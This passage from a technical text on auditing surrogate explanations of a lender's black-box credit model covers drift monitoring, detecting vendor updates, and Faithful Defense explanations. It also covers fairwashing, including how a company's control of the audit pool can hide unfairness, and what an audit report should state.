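The lender can monitor changes in its applicants without any outputs from f. One measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between a feature's cumulative distributions in the old and new data. In the recession example, where the self-employed rise from 20% to 50% of applicants, the statistic for employment type is 0.30. The size of the gap matters more than its statistical significance, because in large samples even trivial changes are significant. A change in the inputs doesn't prove that fidelity has fallen, since fidelity would rise if a larger share of applicants were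 salaried.

The comparisons in step 1 measure fidelity directly. The lender should track them by group, because a fall in fidelity from 70% to 60% among self-employed applicants would lower the overall figure by only two points if they made up a fifth of all applicants. An outside auditor who can't see live decisions needs fresh random queries instead. The lender also needs some fresh queries, since live decisions cover only applications as people submitted them. It can regularly sample the explanations it has shown, change the cited facts in those applications, and check whether f's output changes as the tree predicts.

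Whenever the vendor updates f, the lender needs a new audit, because the old one describes a model no longer in use. The vendor may not announce every update, so the lender could resubmit the same 50 old applications each month. If f always gives the same answer to the same application, any changed answer reveals an update. This check would miss an update that changes 8% of f's decisions only 1.5% of the time (0.92⁵⁰), but it would miss one that changes 1% about 60% of the time.

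#### Old explanations of a retrained model

Explanations of an old model may still be partly right about its replacement. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) tested this on payment data with an isolation forest, a detector that flags transactions that random splits quickly separate from the rest. Ozechi trained the original detector on the first 60% of the transactions and divided the remainder into four consecutive windows of 59,054.

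An attribution method ranked the features behind each anomaly score. Ozechi tested a ranking by replacing its top five features with typical values and measuring how much the score changed, assuming that a more faithful ranking produces a larger change. For the original detector, the change was 9% smaller in the last window than in the first.

The study then applied the original detector's rankings to detectors retrained on later data. Features from the old rankings changed the new detectors' scores 72% to 77% as much as features from the new detectors' own rankings did. They still changed the scores about 14 to 16 times as much as random features did, and the shortfall didn't grow from one window to the next. The test measures how much the scores change, not how many features are correct, so the shortfall doesn't mean that a quarter of the old reasons were wrong.

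These figures come from one dataset and concern an anomaly detector's attributions, so they don't show how a surrogate tree would perform after an update. It is also unclear what data the new detectors were trained on, because the paper describes it in one place as a single window and in another as everything up to that window.

The original fraud detector's F1 score fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over the same windows, so the experiment also doesn't show that explanations can get worse unnoticed. Ozechi acknowledges this but still recommends monitoring explanations separately. That is sensible for a surrogate, because its fidelity can fall even if the black box stays as accurate as before.

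### Deploying a readable model instead

Rudin would object that a lender willing to do all this work should instead deploy a readable model, whose explanations would be exact. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) repeat the objection in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, arguing that approximations of black boxes are often unfaithful, incomplete or misleading, and that modern rule-based models can be about as accurate as black boxes.

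A lender that is free to choose its model has no good reason to use f unless f is clearly more accurate than a readable model. It should at least fit a readable model to repayment records and compare the two. It could also consider deploying the surrogate, so that the path an application takes through the tree would be the real reason for the decision. If f is right on 85% of applications, the surrogate would be right on between 75% and 95%.

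Auditors and others who can't replace f still need surrogates, and replacing f wouldn't explain its past decisions. If a lender used f to refuse an applicant last year, the applicant needs an explanation of f's decision, even if the lender has since switched to a readable model.

#### Partial explanations that are exact by construction

Detailed explanations help competitors copy a model, which gives vendors a commercial reason to avoid readable models. Zhong and colleagues propose Faithful Defense, a method that gives exact reasons while revealing as little of the model as possible. It applies to models that consist of rules and refuse any applicant who satisfies at least one rule. The explanation must include every condition of one rule that the applicant satisfies, and it can also include other true facts about the applicant.

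For example, suppose one rule refuses anyone with under two years in the job. The refusal letter could give the reason as "under two years in the job and debts above half of income". The model does refuse everyone who meets both conditions, because they all satisfy the rule. But a competitor who reads the letter can't tell that a short time in the job is enough on its own for a refusal. The method chooses the extra facts so that the explanation covers as few other applicants as possible.

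On three credit datasets, these explanations never covered an applicant the model approved, as the method guarantees. LIME's explanations covered 3% to 20% of the approved applicants.

Zhong and colleagues' sense of "exact" requires only that the stated conditions together are enough for a refusal, even if one of them is irrelevant. An exact explanation can therefore mislead the applicant in the example about what the decision depends on. If she pays off her debts, the model will refuse her again. Zhong and colleagues would add a notice that there may be other reasons for the refusal, but this wouldn't warn her that one of the stated conditions is irrelevant.

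The lender can't use this method, because it doesn't know f's rules. The vendor could, if f is a rule-based model or can be converted into one. The vendor could then supply reasons with each refusal while keeping f secret, and the lender wouldn't need a surrogate to write its letters.

### Fairwashing

A company accused of discrimination may not want a faithful surrogate, because an unfaithful one can make an unfair black box look fair. Explaining an unfair black box this way is called fairwashing. *Fairwashing* (2019) reports that an automated search found such surrogates for every type of black box tested.

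Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, measured how much fidelity a surrogate loses when it is built to make a black box look fairer than it is. They fitted readable models to the outputs of black boxes while limiting how differently these models could treat two groups, such as men and women. Logistic regressions with less than half of the black box's unfairness still had fidelity above 92% on income data, 96% on bank marketing, 81% on reoffending and 90% on credit-card default.

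Fairwashing lowers fidelity only slightly when the disadvantaged group is small. To shrink the lender's gap in refusal rates from 25 points to five, a surrogate has to approve another 20% of the self-employed. These additional people make up 4% of all applicants, so if the surrogate matched f on everyone else, its fidelity would be 96%.

Neither testing a fairwashed surrogate on new people nor updating the black box reliably exposes it. In the experiments, the surrogate's fidelity and unfairness were similar for people whose data the company hadn't used to build it. On the income data, a fairwashed surrogate with 95% fidelity to a neural network also matched the predictions of three other types of model for 93% to 95% of people.

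Aïvodji and colleagues conclude that fidelity, and changes in it, can be misleading evidence of an explanation's quality. They suggest calculating the range of unfairness among all surrogates with high fidelity. If some are much fairer than the black box, fairwashing is easy. The range measures how easily a company could fairwash but can't show whether it has.

A better defence for an auditor who can query f is to measure refusal rates on f's own decisions instead of the surrogate's. The auditor can also compare the surrogate's average signed errors by group. Balagopalan and colleagues' result implies that these averages must differ by the part of the gap in refusal rates that the surrogate hides, whereas Aïvodji and colleagues offer low fidelity in some subgroups only as a possible sign of fairwashing. Fairness measures that depend on who would have repaid are harder to check, because refused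 applicants have no repayment record.

#### Control over the unlabelled pool

These defences can fail if the company also chooses which applications the auditor sees. Suppose that 1,000 of the 4,000 self-employed applicants have young businesses, that f refuses all of them, and that the tree matches f on 40% of them and on 80% of the other self-employed applicants. The company removes these 1,000 applications before giving the auditor the pool. f refuses 1,000 of the remaining 3,000 self-employed applicants, or 33%. The gap in f's own refusal rates falls from 25 points to 8, and the tree's fidelity rises from 90% to about 93%. A random audit of this pool would confirm both figures, because every answer from f is genuine.

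A company that supplies stand-in labels has even more control, because it can choose a model fairer than f to produce them. The surrogate would then imitate that model instead of f, and fidelity measured on the same labels would not reveal the substitution. New queries to f would expose the false labels, but detecting the missing applicants would require an independently chosen pool.

Aïvodji and colleagues split their data at random, so they didn't test how much controlling the pool adds to fairwashing. They do cite earlier work on a related deception, in which a company explains its model with a biased sample of the training data.

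### What an audit report must state

To let readers judge the surrogate's explanations, an audit report must state at least:

- which version of f the audit covers, when the auditor queried it, and what changes would require a new audit
- who chose the pool of applications, how they chose it, and which kinds of applicant it leaves out
- how many training labels came from f and how many came from other models or recorded outcomes
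- the surrogate's fidelity in each group on fresh random queries to f, with margins of error and the direction of the disagreements
- f's own refusal rate in each group
- how often f responded as the surrogate predicted when the auditor changed the facts cited in explanations
- what share of explanations the lender withholds in each group, and what those applicants receive instead
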